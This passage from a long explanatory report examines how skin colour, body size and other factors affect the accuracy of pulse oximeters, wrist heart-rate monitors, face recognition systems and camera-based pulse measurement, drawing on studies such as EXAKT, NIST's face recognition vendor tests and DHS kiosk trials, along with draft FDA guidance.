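The difference in missed cases was far larger. The home-monitoring scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and Martin and colleagues counted how often a patient with a true saturation of 92% or less got a reading above 94%. Depending on the oximeter model, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% for dark skin. The gap within a single model ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. Dark-skinned patients were missed 2.3 to 7.1 times as often as light-skinned patients, and they had fewer false alarms.

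Miss rates also varied widely between models. The highest for light skin (26.9%) was well above the lowest for dark skin (7.6%). Models that tended to read low missed fewer cases regardless of skin colour, but gave more false alarms.

A higher threshold for dark skin would probably close only part of the gap. Martin and colleagues also computed how well the readings separated low from adequate saturation across all possible thresholds, and this too tended to get worse as skin got darker.

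The study's patients were critically ill, and such people often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can make the effect of skin colour larger. The gap may therefore be smaller in people who are well enough to be at home. Only 95 of the blood samples had a saturation below 88%, too few to estimate precisely how often the devices miss severe cases. The study did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use, so it provides little evidence about their accuracy.

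### Why a small error causes many misses

An error of a point or so matters because many patients have readings close to the threshold. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the sensor's readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and an alarm goes off at 94% or below. If the average reading is 91.5%, the alarm fails to go off only when a reading is more than 2.5 points above average, which happens about 11% of the time. If the average reading is 93.0%, a reading only has to be more than 1 point above average, and the alarm fails about 31% of the time.

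The table also includes two intermediate values. Its last column gives the root mean square error, √(systematic error² + noise²), which is the usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy.

| Average reading | Systematic error | Missed cases | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% | 0.5 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 92.0% | 1.0 | 16% | 2.2 |
| 92.5% | 1.5 | 23% | 2.5 |
| 93.0% | 2.0 | 31% | 2.8 |

Misses nearly triple from the first row to the last, yet the root mean square error stays below the 3-point limit that US regulators recommend in every row. Noise makes up most of this error and hides the systematic part. In EXAKT, the root mean square error showed no consistent pattern by skin colour, although the miss rates differed several-fold.

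The same upward shift also reduces false alarms. If a patient's oxygen level is a healthy 96% and the device reads low, showing 94.5% on average, about 40% of readings set off the alarm. If the shift raises the average reading to 96.0%, about 16% do. For this reason, Martin and colleagues reject the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse on dark skin. However, fewer false alarms hardly make up for more missed cases.

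### When most readings are too low

EquiOx, a study at a San Francisco hospital, seems at first to contradict these findings. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* summarizes the results, which Carolyn Hendrickson presented at a conference in March 2025. The researchers compared 1,760 pairs of oximeter readings and blood samples from 631 intensive care patients. The median reading was 1.7 points too low overall. It was too low in every skin colour group, but by less on darker skin, which would make the oximeters more accurate there on average.

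In both EquiOx and EXAKT, oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light. The difference in EquiOx was 0.5 points after adjustment, close to the bottom of EXAKT's range. A higher reading can be more or less accurate, depending on the device's existing error. If an oximeter reads 1.7 points too low on light skin at a saturation of 97%, and 1 point too high at 88%, adding half a point for dark skin would make the first reading more accurate and the second less accurate.

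Intensive care patients often receive oxygen, so most of their saturation readings are high. In EXAKT, half of all blood samples showed a saturation of 96% or more. If the San Francisco patients were similar, the EquiOx average mainly reflects readings from patients with enough oxygen. The dangerous errors were in the 20% of readings that were too high, which were more likely in patients with dark skin, low true saturation or poor circulation.

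Poor circulation can add to the effect of pigment. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* cites a study of healthy volunteers by Gudelunas and colleagues. Among those with dark skin and low blood flow, a Masimo oximeter missed low oxygen in 30.2% of readings and a Nellcor oximeter in 7.9%. A test on warm, healthy fingers may therefore understate the problem. The root mean square error in EquiOx was 3.9 points. Hendrickson told the American College of Cardiology (2025) that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the volunteers in validation studies.

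### From the reading to a sleep apnea score

Software often computes scores from oximeter readings, and errors in the readings can carry over into the scores. In sleep apnea, breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during the night. Clinics rate its severity by counting these events, and one common rule counts certain events only if oxygen saturation drops by at least 4 percentage points.

Azarbarzin and colleagues examined the 4% rule in two large US studies, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), a reprinted hospital press release. They identified breathing events from airflow alone, then checked what share also met the rule. That share was 21% lower in Black participants than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When they scored severity by the heart's response to the events, they found no comparable difference.

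The sensor's error causes this only if it grows as saturation falls, as it did under the pigs' dark skin. A constant error would cancel out when the drop is calculated. Suppose saturation falls from 96% to 91.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. If the oximeter reads 0.5 points too high at the start and 1.5 points too high at the end, it shows a drop of only 3.5 points, and the event doesn't count.

The sensor is a plausible cause, but the study can't prove it, because sleep studies don't normally include arterial blood samples and the comparison was by race. Oxygen might really fall less during an event in some people, for instance because their events are shorter. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later heart disease or death in both studies, while the oxygen scores had no significant association with either, which suggests that the oxygen score loses information. Azarbarzin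 argues that the measurements should be accurate for everyone, and does not want diagnostic thresholds to differ by race.

### What regulators ask of makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical oximeters before they go on sale. Its current guidance, *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), says makers should test at least 10 people, of whom at least two, or 15% if that is more, should have dark skin, MedTech Dive reports. Two people are too few for a precise estimate. If people's average errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average for two people would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, as large as most of the gaps in EXAKT. The international standard for oximeters also requires only 10 people and, according to Martin and colleagues, has no requirement on skin colour.

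In January 2025 the FDA proposed a much larger test in its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). Makers would test at least 150 healthy adults and collect at least 3,000 oximeter readings paired with blood samples, at saturations from 70 to 100%. Testers would rate each person's forehead on the ten-shade Monk scale and also measure it with a colour meter. At least a quarter of participants would have to fall into each of three groups (shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10), and half of the darkest group would need an individual typology angle (ITA) of −50° or lower. Testers would also measure skin colour where the sensor sits.

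An oximeter would pass if it met three criteria:

- its root mean square error is below 3 points;
- the average error differs between any two Monk groups by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points from 70 to 85%;
- the same limits hold for a difference of 100° in ITA at the sensor.

The draft would also require makers to report how many readings were missing or invalid and to keep the affected participants in the analysis, so that a device could not pass by failing to give readings for difficult cases.

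Labels would describe the people in the test and warn that skin colour can affect readings, especially when oxygen is very low. If a device passed, its maker could state on the package that the device performs comparably across skin tones. The FDA recommends that makers of oximeters already on sale collect and submit new data. It promises to review most of these submissions within 30 days and to publish a list of the devices that pass.

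Martin and colleagues object to the limit of 1.5 points, which is at the upper end of the differences they measured. Those differences occurred alongside large gaps in missed cases, and in the table above a shift of 1.5 points raises misses from 11% to 31%. The draft is somewhat stricter than a simple cap on the measured difference, because the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie below the limit. If the standard error were 0.3 points, a device would need a measured difference of about 0.9 points or less to pass. But even a true difference of half a point would raise misses from 11% to 16% in the example, and none of the three criteria measures missed cases directly.

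Another weakness is that the participants are healthy volunteers, who don't have the poor circulation of many patients. The FDA suggests a bench test with a simulator for devices meant to work with low blood flow, but that may not be enough. *Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* found no relation between error and signal strength on a simulator, although Gudelunas and colleagues had found that blood flow affected the error in volunteers.

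If Benner and colleagues are right about the cause, makers can't meet a stricter limit by recalibrating on a more varied group, because that shifts all users' readings together. They would need light sources with a narrower spectrum, or a correction based on measured skin colour, which the section "Choosing a remedy" discusses.

The new FDA guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the agency's *Pulse Oximeters* web page, and the 2013 version applies until a final one replaces it. Even the final version would be a recommendation, so makers could propose other ways to show that their devices work. A company's claim of equal performance therefore needs checking against its data. The most useful figures are the miss rates for light and dark skin at the alarm threshold used in practice, along with the number of dark-skinned people tested and how many of them had poor circulation.

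## Heart rate from wrist devices

A pulse oximeter compares how strongly two colours of light pulse, so anything that distorts one colour more than the other distorts the reading. Measuring heart rate with a watch is easier, because it requires only the time between one pulse and the next. Dark skin can weaken the signal without changing that time. If the pulse becomes too faint to detect, the watch may show a badly wrong heart rate or none at all.

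### From green light to beats per minute

Blood reflects red light and absorbs green. The Apple Watch flashes green LEDs at the wrist hundreds of times per second while a detector measures the light that comes back. Each heartbeat sends more blood through the wrist, which absorbs more of the light, so the returning light dips. If the dips are half a second apart, the heart rate is 120 beats per minute (bpm).

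Melanin absorbs green light strongly, so less of it reaches the blood. People with obesity tend to have thicker skin with fewer small blood vessels, and deeper arteries, which can also weaken the signal. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites computer simulations of both effects. In these simulations, signal quality (the pulsing part of the light divided by the steady part) fell by up to 15% from the lightest to the darkest Fitzpatrick type, and by more than 60% from normal weight to severe obesity. The signal can also weaken when cold narrows the blood vessels, a loose strap breaks contact with the skin, or tattoo ink blocks the light.

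Movement adds signals unrelated to the heartbeat. Arteries hold only about 30% of the blood in wrist tissue, according to a technical paper by Apple (2024). The rest is in veins, where it doesn't pulse but does shift when the arm moves. The software can also mistake the rhythm of someone's steps for their pulse and show 110 bpm when the heart is beating at 90. This presumably happens more easily when the pulse signal is weak, so a gap in accuracy between skin colours could appear during exercise even if there is none at rest.

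To compensate for a poor signal, the Apple Watch adjusts its LED brightness, detector sensitivity and sampling rate. According to Digital Trends' *Does skin tone affect PPG heart rate sensor accuracy*, Garmin has said that its sensors may have to work harder on some skin, which uses slightly more battery power. The software then uses the motion sensor to filter out movement. If the signal is still too poor, the watch withholds the reading, because Apple designed its algorithms to favor accuracy over coverage, which it calls "availability".

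Apple reports that on everyday walks, its watch gave a heart rate reading 91% of the time, and 87% of those readings were within 5 bpm of a chest strap. The watch therefore gave a reading that close about 79% of the time (0.91 × 0.87), compared with about 95% on a laboratory treadmill. Apple says it tests its sensors on a wide range of skin tones, but it doesn't break these figures down by skin colour, weight or age.

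### The dispute over skin colour

In *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested six devices on 53 people, with seven to ten people of each Fitzpatrick skin type. The participants sat, breathed deeply, walked and typed while an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) provided the reference measurement. The average error was about 30% higher during activity than at rest. During walking, the average error ranged from 4.6 bpm for an Apple Watch to 19.8 bpm for an armband sold to researchers.

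Skin colour had no significant effect overall. The average error during walking was largest in skin type IV and smallest in type III, so melanin doesn't seem to be the cause. But the effect of skin colour differed significantly between devices, mainly because of the armband.

Colvonen (2021), in *Response To*, objected that the study included too few people with the darkest skin. Fitzpatrick type VI covers a wide range of skin tones, and devices may fail only at its darkest end. He also argued that skin colour may matter only in combination with another factor, such as sweat, arm hair or body mass, and that a small study could easily miss this.

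In *Reply*, Bent, Enache and colleagues (2021) cited a calculation that a sample of 48 people would be enough. They added that errors varied no more among people with dark skin than among others, and that weight and body fat had no effect. They had also tried to measure skin colour with an instrument, but its readings did not distinguish even the lightest skin from the darkest.

The sample-size calculation supports Colvonen. In both papers, Bent and colleagues give its false alarm rate as 0.5 instead of the usual 0.05. This could be a misprint, but a rate of 0.5 does produce their figure of eight people per group. With a rate of 0.05, they would have needed about 25 per group, or 150 in all. The study is good evidence against a large effect on every device, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

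A systematic review by Koerber and colleagues covered ten studies up to July 2021, with 469 participants. Four studies found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results. All ten judged skin colour by eye or by questionnaire. In the six that reported a Fitzpatrick score, the average was 3.5, the middle of the scale, according to Healio's *Smartwatch heart data less accurate for people with darker skin tones* (2022).

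An even split is not evidence that skin colour makes no difference. If it made none, each study would still have about a 5% chance of finding an effect, and the chance of four or more out of ten finding one would be about one in a thousand. Part of the excess could be explained by studies that found no effect and were never published. A real effect would produce a split if the studies were small, or if it occurred only with some devices and activities.

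A later experiment suggests that the accuracy gap between skin tones depends on activity. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) had 25 young adults wear a Fitbit on an exercise bike. At rest, the average error was 2.3 bpm for light skin and 3.0 for dark skin. During hard cycling, it was 3.5 bpm for light skin, 14.9 for medium and 16.5 for dark. The standard deviation in the dark-skinned group was 26.5 bpm, well above the average error, so many readings were probably close and some far off, as would be expected if the watch sometimes lost the pulse.

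But the groups also differed in sex and weight. All eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, and the group with dark skin was 11 kilos heavier on average. *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research* cites evidence of larger errors in men and in people with a high body mass index (BMI), although not every study has found an effect of BMI.

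### Readings that go missing

In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) measured skin colour with a colour meter where each device was worn. Their 28 participants wore an Apple Watch, a Garmin fitness tracker and a SlateSafety upper-arm band sold for monitoring workers. They sat still, cycled for 40 minutes at increasing effort and rested again, while a chest strap recorded their reference heart rate. Skin colour had no significant effect on the average error of the Apple and Garmin devices. The arm band's error was about 1 bpm larger on the darkest skin than on the lightest, which is too small a difference to matter for most purposes.

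Missing readings were distributed much less equally across skin tones. Ten participants (36%) had dark skin, which the study defined as an individual typology angle (ITA) below 10°. Excluding known recording failures, these ten accounted for 50% of the Apple Watch's missing data and 85% of the arm band's, but only 33% of the Garmin's. They also accounted for 56 to 62% of the outliers on each device. The Apple Watch lost only 2% of its data without explanation, while the arm band lost 20%.

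These percentages allow a rough estimate of what happened to the arm band's readings in each group, assuming that every session lasted the planned 55 minutes:

| Arm band readings | Dark skin (10 people) | Other participants (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 48% | 5% |
| Removed as outliers | 4% | 1% |
| Left for the analysis | 48% | 94% |

The 1 bpm difference was therefore calculated with only about half the readings that the dark-skinned participants should have had. The missing readings add up to nearly five full sessions, so they may come from a few people on whom the band barely worked, or from a fault unrelated to skin. Whatever the cause, an employer using the band to protect workers from overexertion would have more reason to worry about the missing readings than about the 1 bpm difference.

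Mulholland and colleagues removed outliers before testing for an effect of skin colour, and they acknowledge that the outliers and missing data may help explain why they found so little effect. Removing outliers is common practice and does no harm if they are random glitches, but it can hide a gap in accuracy if they come mostly from one group. Suppose a watch is normally off by 2 bpm on everyone, but by 40 bpm when it loses the pulse, which happens in 1% of readings on light skin and 7% on dark skin. The average errors are 2.4 and 4.7 bpm. If an analyst deletes the readings that are off by 40 bpm, both averages become 2 bpm.

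In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) fitted 25 tattooed adults with one armband over a tattoo and another on bare skin of the same arm. At rest, the average error was 22.9% on tattooed skin and below 5% on bare skin. For nine people, the band over the tattoo sometimes showed a heart rate of zero. When the researchers deleted those 1,486 readings, about a fifth of the total, the error fell to 4.2%, within the study's 5% limit. The band was fairly accurate when it found a pulse, but a buyer also needs to know how often it fails to find one.

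Bent and colleagues found no differences in missing data between skin types, but their method was crude. They compared the number of readings with the number they expected, so extra readings at one moment could offset gaps at another. One device took readings so often during walking that its calculated share of missing data was minus 14%.

Testers can report coverage and give results with and without the outliers. They can also report the share of time each group had a reading within, say, 5 bpm of the reference, counting missing readings as failures.

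### Body size and the direction of errors

Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 58 Hispanic adults as they alternated between moderate and hard cycling. The average error ranged from 2.5 bpm for the Apple Watch to 3.9 bpm for the Fitbit. The average error as a percentage of heart rate was 4.5% in people with Fitzpatrick skin type V, compared with 2.9% in type III and 2.7% in type IV. Only four people had type V and none had type VI, so the researchers treat this result as provisional.

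People with a BMI above 30 had errors of about the same average size as people with a BMI below 25, but their errors were more biased in one direction and their readings agreed less well with the reference. Errors in both directions largely cancel out over a workout, so a consistent bias has more effect on anything calculated from heart rate over time, such as calories burned. It can also push a reading over a fixed alert threshold.

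Errors in this study shrank slightly as heart rate rose, the opposite of what Hung and colleagues saw in people with darker skin. The two studies used different Fitbit models, and neither had more than nine people with Fitzpatrick type V or VI.

*The Representation of Different Populations in Studies Assessing the Validity* (Schipper, 2026) reviewed 186 studies that checked consumer wearables against a reference. Only 19% reported participants' Fitzpatrick skin types. In studies with a breakdown, the median share of participants was 0% for both type V and type VI, the two darkest. The median share was also 0% for people over 65 and for people with obesity. An estimated 97% of the older participants were in studies of patients, so there is little evidence on healthy older people.

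### Irregular heartbeats and blood pressure

An alert for atrial fibrillation depends on the timing of individual beats, so a few missed pulses affect it more than they affect an average heart rate. There is little evidence on how the accuracy of beat timing varies with skin colour. HCPLive's *Wearable tech for cardiac monitoring may give spotty inaccurate data* reports that only one of the ten studies in Koerber's review examined beat timing. That study found significantly less accurate timing on darker skin, although the correlation with an ECG was still 0.98. Bent and colleagues found no difference between skin types in measures of beat-to-beat variation, but they could test only one device, and only at rest.

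Apple reports that its watch could time the pulse for 92% of each recording in people with a normal rhythm and 88% in people with persistent atrial fibrillation. Apple gives no figures by skin colour, age or weight.

Missing readings can make such alerts much less likely to go off. Suppose an alert requires five irregular readings out of eight attempts, and the wearer's heartbeat is irregular throughout. If each attempt has a 90% chance of giving a usable reading, the alert goes off more than 99% of the time. If the chance is 50%, it goes off only about 36% of the time, even though every reading the watch obtains is correct.

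The newest evidence on blood pressure by demographic group is a projection. In a 2026 letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, researchers applied the error rates of Apple's hypertension feature to US population statistics. According to MedTech Dive, they estimated that about 69% of people who get an alert have hypertension and about 79% of people who get no alert don't have it. The results varied by age, race and ethnicity.

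Much of that variation would arise even if the watch worked equally well on everyone, because hypertension is more common in some groups than in others. In Apple's trial, 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of people without it received alerts. At those rates, 57% of alerts would be correct in a group where 20% have hypertension, and 84% in a group where half do. But the absence of an alert would be less reassuring in the second group, where 39% of people who got none would have hypertension, compared with 14% in the first. University of Utah Health (2026) also stresses that what an alert means depends on the wearer's age and other traits.

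This kind of projection can't show whether the sensor works less well on some people's skin. Few studies of other devices can help, because only one of the seven blood pressure studies in Schipper's review reported participants' skin type.

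## Cameras, face recognition and pulse readings from video

A camera usually relies on the light in the room, whereas a smartwatch sits against the skin and supplies its own. The camera also has to fit a face and everything around it into one picture. Its settings can therefore suit some faces better than others before any model receives the image.

### How a camera favors some faces

Automatic exposure sets how long the sensor collects light and how much the signal is amplified, so that the picture as a whole is neither too dark nor too bright. When people stand in front of a bright window, the camera shortens the exposure and every face gets darker. Dark skin reflects less light, so it falls closest to the bottom of the camera's dynamic range, the span between the darkest and brightest detail the camera can record. A longer exposure would help, but it might turn pale skin into a featureless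 white patch. MeriTalk reports that in tests by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), some camera systems had trouble correctly exposing darker skin and, to a lesser extent, extremely light skin.

Dark areas of a picture also have more noise relative to their signal. Light arrives in separate particles (photons), and the count at a pixel that collects n photons on average varies by about √n. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons from a light cheek and 1,600 from a dark one, the noise is 100 photons (1% of the signal) on the light cheek and 40 photons (2.5%) on the dark one. A shadow beside the nose that changes the brightness by 5% is then five times the noise on the light face but only twice the noise on the dark one. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal. Compression can make the problem worse by rounding away faint detail to save space.

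Camera position also affects accuracy. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a "capture envelope" of conditions in which recognition works well. It allows the head to tilt up or down by about 5°. A camera one metre away reaches that limit when it is 9 cm above or below the face of someone looking straight ahead. A camera fixed at one height will therefore photograph very tall and very short people at a worse angle, and since men are taller on average, the resulting loss of accuracy can look like a difference between the sexes.

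### Gender Shades

Much of the public concern about faces and skin colour goes back to Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) quotes the audit's best-known figures, error rates of 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Each is the highest error rate that any of the three programs had for that group, and the two come from different programs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit a year later, the three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

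The Gender Shades figures are error rates for guessing a person's sex from a photo, though news reports often presented them as error rates for face recognition. A face recognition program decides whether two images show the same person, and it can do that well even if it is poor at guessing sex. The figures are also too old to describe products on sale now.

### False matches and false non-matches

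Face recognition software converts each photograph of a face into a list of numbers and computes a similarity score for two lists. If the score reaches a threshold, the software reports a match. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person fall below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

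Someone whose phone fails to recognize them can usually try again, Grother told NIST in 2019, but a false match in a police search can put the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 18.27 million images to test algorithms that developers had submitted. False match rates commonly differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

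The gap in false matches is still large for some algorithms. In his 2026 talk, Grother showed results for one of them, using pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. The same threshold was used for everyone, set to give an overall false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. The last column of the table, calculated from his figures, shows the chance that a man who is not in a database of 1,000 such men will still match someone in it.

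| Country of birth | False match rate | Chance of a false match in a search of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 | 4% |
| India | 1 in 3,700 | 24% |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 | 32% |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 | 46% |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 | 48% |

The formula for the last column is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of people in the database. It applies only to software that searches by comparing the new face with each stored face in turn, and not all software does this.

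Grother also showed direct tests of search algorithms, with thresholds meant to produce a false alarm in 1 of 500 searches. For one algorithm, the actual rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Many other algorithms in the same chart had a rate of around 1 in 10 for the worst-affected group, and some of the better ones had a rate of about 1 in 25.

Gaps this large are avoidable. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, the French company Idemia announced in 2022 that its algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups in NIST's test of one-to-one comparison. The company also said its algorithm was the fairest of the 100 most accurate. Buyers can check such claims on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which lists the ratio between the worst and the best group for each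 algorithm.

### Why the two errors have different causes

Poor photographs are the main cause of false non-matches. If one of two pictures of a person is too dark or taken from below, the software extracts different numbers from it and their similarity score drops. According to NIST, photography alone can create a gap between groups, for example by underexposing dark skin, overexposing fair skin or setting the camera at the wrong height.

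False match rates differ between groups even in the high-quality portraits NIST uses to measure them. They depend on the similarity scores a model gives to different people in the same group. A model trained mainly on European faces learns the features that distinguish Europeans from each other, and these may be less useful for distinguishing people from Ghana or Vietnam. Pairs of different people in those groups then get higher scores, and more pass the common threshold. In Grother's chart, Polish and Ghanaian men were falsely matched with each other at most about once in a million comparisons, while the rate among Ghanaian men was 1 in 1,550.

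Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2020) found that five commercial face recognition algorithms all gave higher similarity scores to pairs of different people if they shared a sex and race. An iris recognition algorithm, which the researchers included as a control, did not. They point out that if a most-wanted list consists mostly of men, an innocent man is more likely than an innocent woman to match someone on it.

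Better cameras can therefore reduce false non-matches but will do little about the gaps between groups in false matches. But Grother showed that very small images and heads turned to the side can raise both error rates, because the model produces unreliable numbers for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

### The same people in front of different cameras

The DHS tests complete systems with volunteers at a facility in Maryland, so it can separate the effect of the camera from that of the matching software. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) evaluated 11 commercial acquisition systems, each consisting of a camera and the software that takes the picture, and used one matching algorithm for all the images. When the algorithm compared two pictures of the same person, people with lighter faces got higher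 scores, but the size of the gap depended on the acquisition system. Since the algorithm was always the same, this variation must have come from how the systems took the pictures.

Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm. For each combination, they looked for the set of traits that best predicted a person's score. That set included the lightness of the face for 61% of the combinations and race for only 6%, always together with lightness. This suggests that much of the apparent effect of race on these scores comes from how much light the face reflects. Taller people tended to have lower scores, probably because of the camera's height.

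Women had lower scores than men in 46% of the combinations, but in less than half that share when both pictures were taken on the same day. This is probably because women change their hairstyle and make-up more between pictures. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations* also concludes that accuracy depends most directly on how much of the face is visible, which varies with hairstyle.

A later DHS report covered 158 combinations. Darker skin lowered scores in 57% of them and glasses in 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* (2023). A lower score is not yet an error, however. If the threshold is 50 and two groups average 90 and 80, both may pass almost every time, and the difference will matter only once worse light or an older photograph lowers everyone's scores. (Ageing faces and masks belong to the section on change over time.)

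The largest gap in the DHS tests arose before face matching began. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers use two kiosks soon to be widely used at travel checkpoints. The first kiosk failed to get a usable picture of 2 people (0.32%), and the second failed for 44 (7.05%). After adjustment for age, glasses and head coverings, the second kiosk's estimated failure rate was 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample and 8.03% for the darkest.

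The second kiosk used an old face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. A detector finds the face in the picture, and without it no later step can begin. To find out whether it was to blame, the researchers ran three free detectors on the pictures from the first kiosk and on carefully posed portraits of the same people:

| Detector | Faces missed in portraits | Faces missed in kiosk pictures |
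|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, older method | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, older method | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

On the kiosk pictures, the older OpenCV detector's estimated failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. Dlib's failure rate depended most on height and reached 22.8% for the tallest person. Both maximums are rough estimates, with standard errors of 8 and 12 percentage points. The neural network found every face in the same pictures, so they contained enough information for detection. The older detectors also did well on the portraits, and the gap appeared only when they were used on the more difficult kiosk pictures. A developer who had tested the detector on portraits, or mostly on people with light skin, would probably have missed it.

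The DHS found no such gap when it tested CAT-2, the identity check that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at US airports, on more than 1,600 volunteers. Face capture and recognition each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant difference by age, sex, race or skin tone, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). The test can't rule out a modest gap, however. If each volunteer made one attempt, there were at most about 16 failures at each step, too few to compare several groups precisely. According to MeriTalk, the same DHS report also covers a prototype for the TSA's PreCheck lanes, which captured faces only 88 to 97% of the time and did worse on darker skin. The DHS responded by adding a button for taking the picture manually.

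### Reading the pulse from a face

The pulse that a watch detects at the wrist also changes the colour of the face, too slightly for the eye to see but enough for a camera to record. Remote photoplethysmography (remote PPG) uses this change to measure the pulse from video. The software finds the face, averages the skin colour in each frame, and looks for the strongest regular rhythm across frames.

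Pigment absorbs some of the light that would carry the pulse, as it does with a watch. Light reflected from the skin's surface does not pass through the pigment, so it is equally strong on light and dark skin, but it carries no pulse. Suppose the surface reflects 4 units of light from any face, the deeper layers return 40 units from light skin and 8 from dark skin, and 1% of the deeper light pulses. The pulse is then 0.4 units on light skin and 0.08 on dark skin, or 0.9% and 0.7% of all the light. If the camera's own noise is the limit, the fivefold drop in absolute strength matters more than the drop in share. With the same noise in each pixel, the software would have to average 25 times as many pixels to make the weaker pulse equally clear.

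Google researchers ran the largest test so far, reported in *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025). Their system films the user's face for eight seconds after they unlock the phone. It estimates heart rate with a level of confidence, and withholds the result if the confidence is too low. The researchers deliberately recruited many people with very dark skin. For the final test, 101 people used their own phones in daily life while a chest strap recorded their heart rate. Participants rated their own skin tone on the Monk scale.

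| Monk shade | Average error, daily life | Videos that gave a reading | Average error, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (lightest) | 5.0% | 58% | 3.8% |
| 5–7 | 5.1% | 45% | 4.4% |
| 8–10 (darkest) | 7.8% | 25% | 8.9% |

(The laboratory test used a different set of people and sorted them by colour meter.)

Liao and colleagues call the system accurate and equitable for all skin tones. Every group's average error was below 10%, the industry's usual limit for heart-rate monitors. The error for the darkest group was 5.8 bpm, an improvement on older methods, for which an earlier analysis they cite found errors of 13.6 bpm for the darkest Fitzpatrick type and about 3.4 bpm for all others. They count a system as equitable if no group's error exceeds that of the others by 5 percentage points or more. Since the other groups' error was about 5%, this rule would accept an error nearly twice as large.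 The darkest group's error was 2.75 points higher than that of the others (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.70), a statistically significant difference.

Coverage differs more between skin tones than error does, and the difference in coverage probably hides part of the difference in error. The system gave readings for the clearest quarter of the videos of dark-skinned people and for well over half of those of light-skinned people. Missing readings also affect the daily resting heart rate, because the system needs at least 20 readings to calculate it. At these rates, someone who unlocks the phone 60 times a day would get about 35 readings with light skin and 15 with dark skin. The participants recorded 231 videos a day on average, so most of them had enough readings.

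Differences in phones, lighting and physical activity may also play a part, according to Liao and colleagues. In the laboratory, errors on the darkest skin were highest under incandescent bulbs, which give off little green light. The researchers suggest better exposure settings and more attempts when the signal is weak. The study has since appeared in *Nature* as *Passive heart-rate monitoring during smartphone use in everyday life*, with a public set of videos and a trained model.

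Smaller studies from 2026 find gaps of varying size. *CardiacMamba* (2026) compares several methods of measuring heart rate on recordings of 91 people, 14 of them with dark skin. The average error differed between light and dark skin by 5.0 and 4.4 bpm for two older methods that use colour formulas, and by 2.2 bpm for a neural network. It also differed by 1.3 bpm for radar, which detects chest movement and shouldn't depend on pigment. With only 14 dark-skinned people, a difference of about 1 bpm can therefore arise for reasons other than pigment, but the gaps for the older methods are well above that.

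Software can also estimate breathing rate from face video. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) reports higher errors for Fitzpatrick skin types II and VI than for the types between them. The error for type VI was 2.9 breaths per minute, which the paper calls comparable, although its lowest overall error was 1.0.

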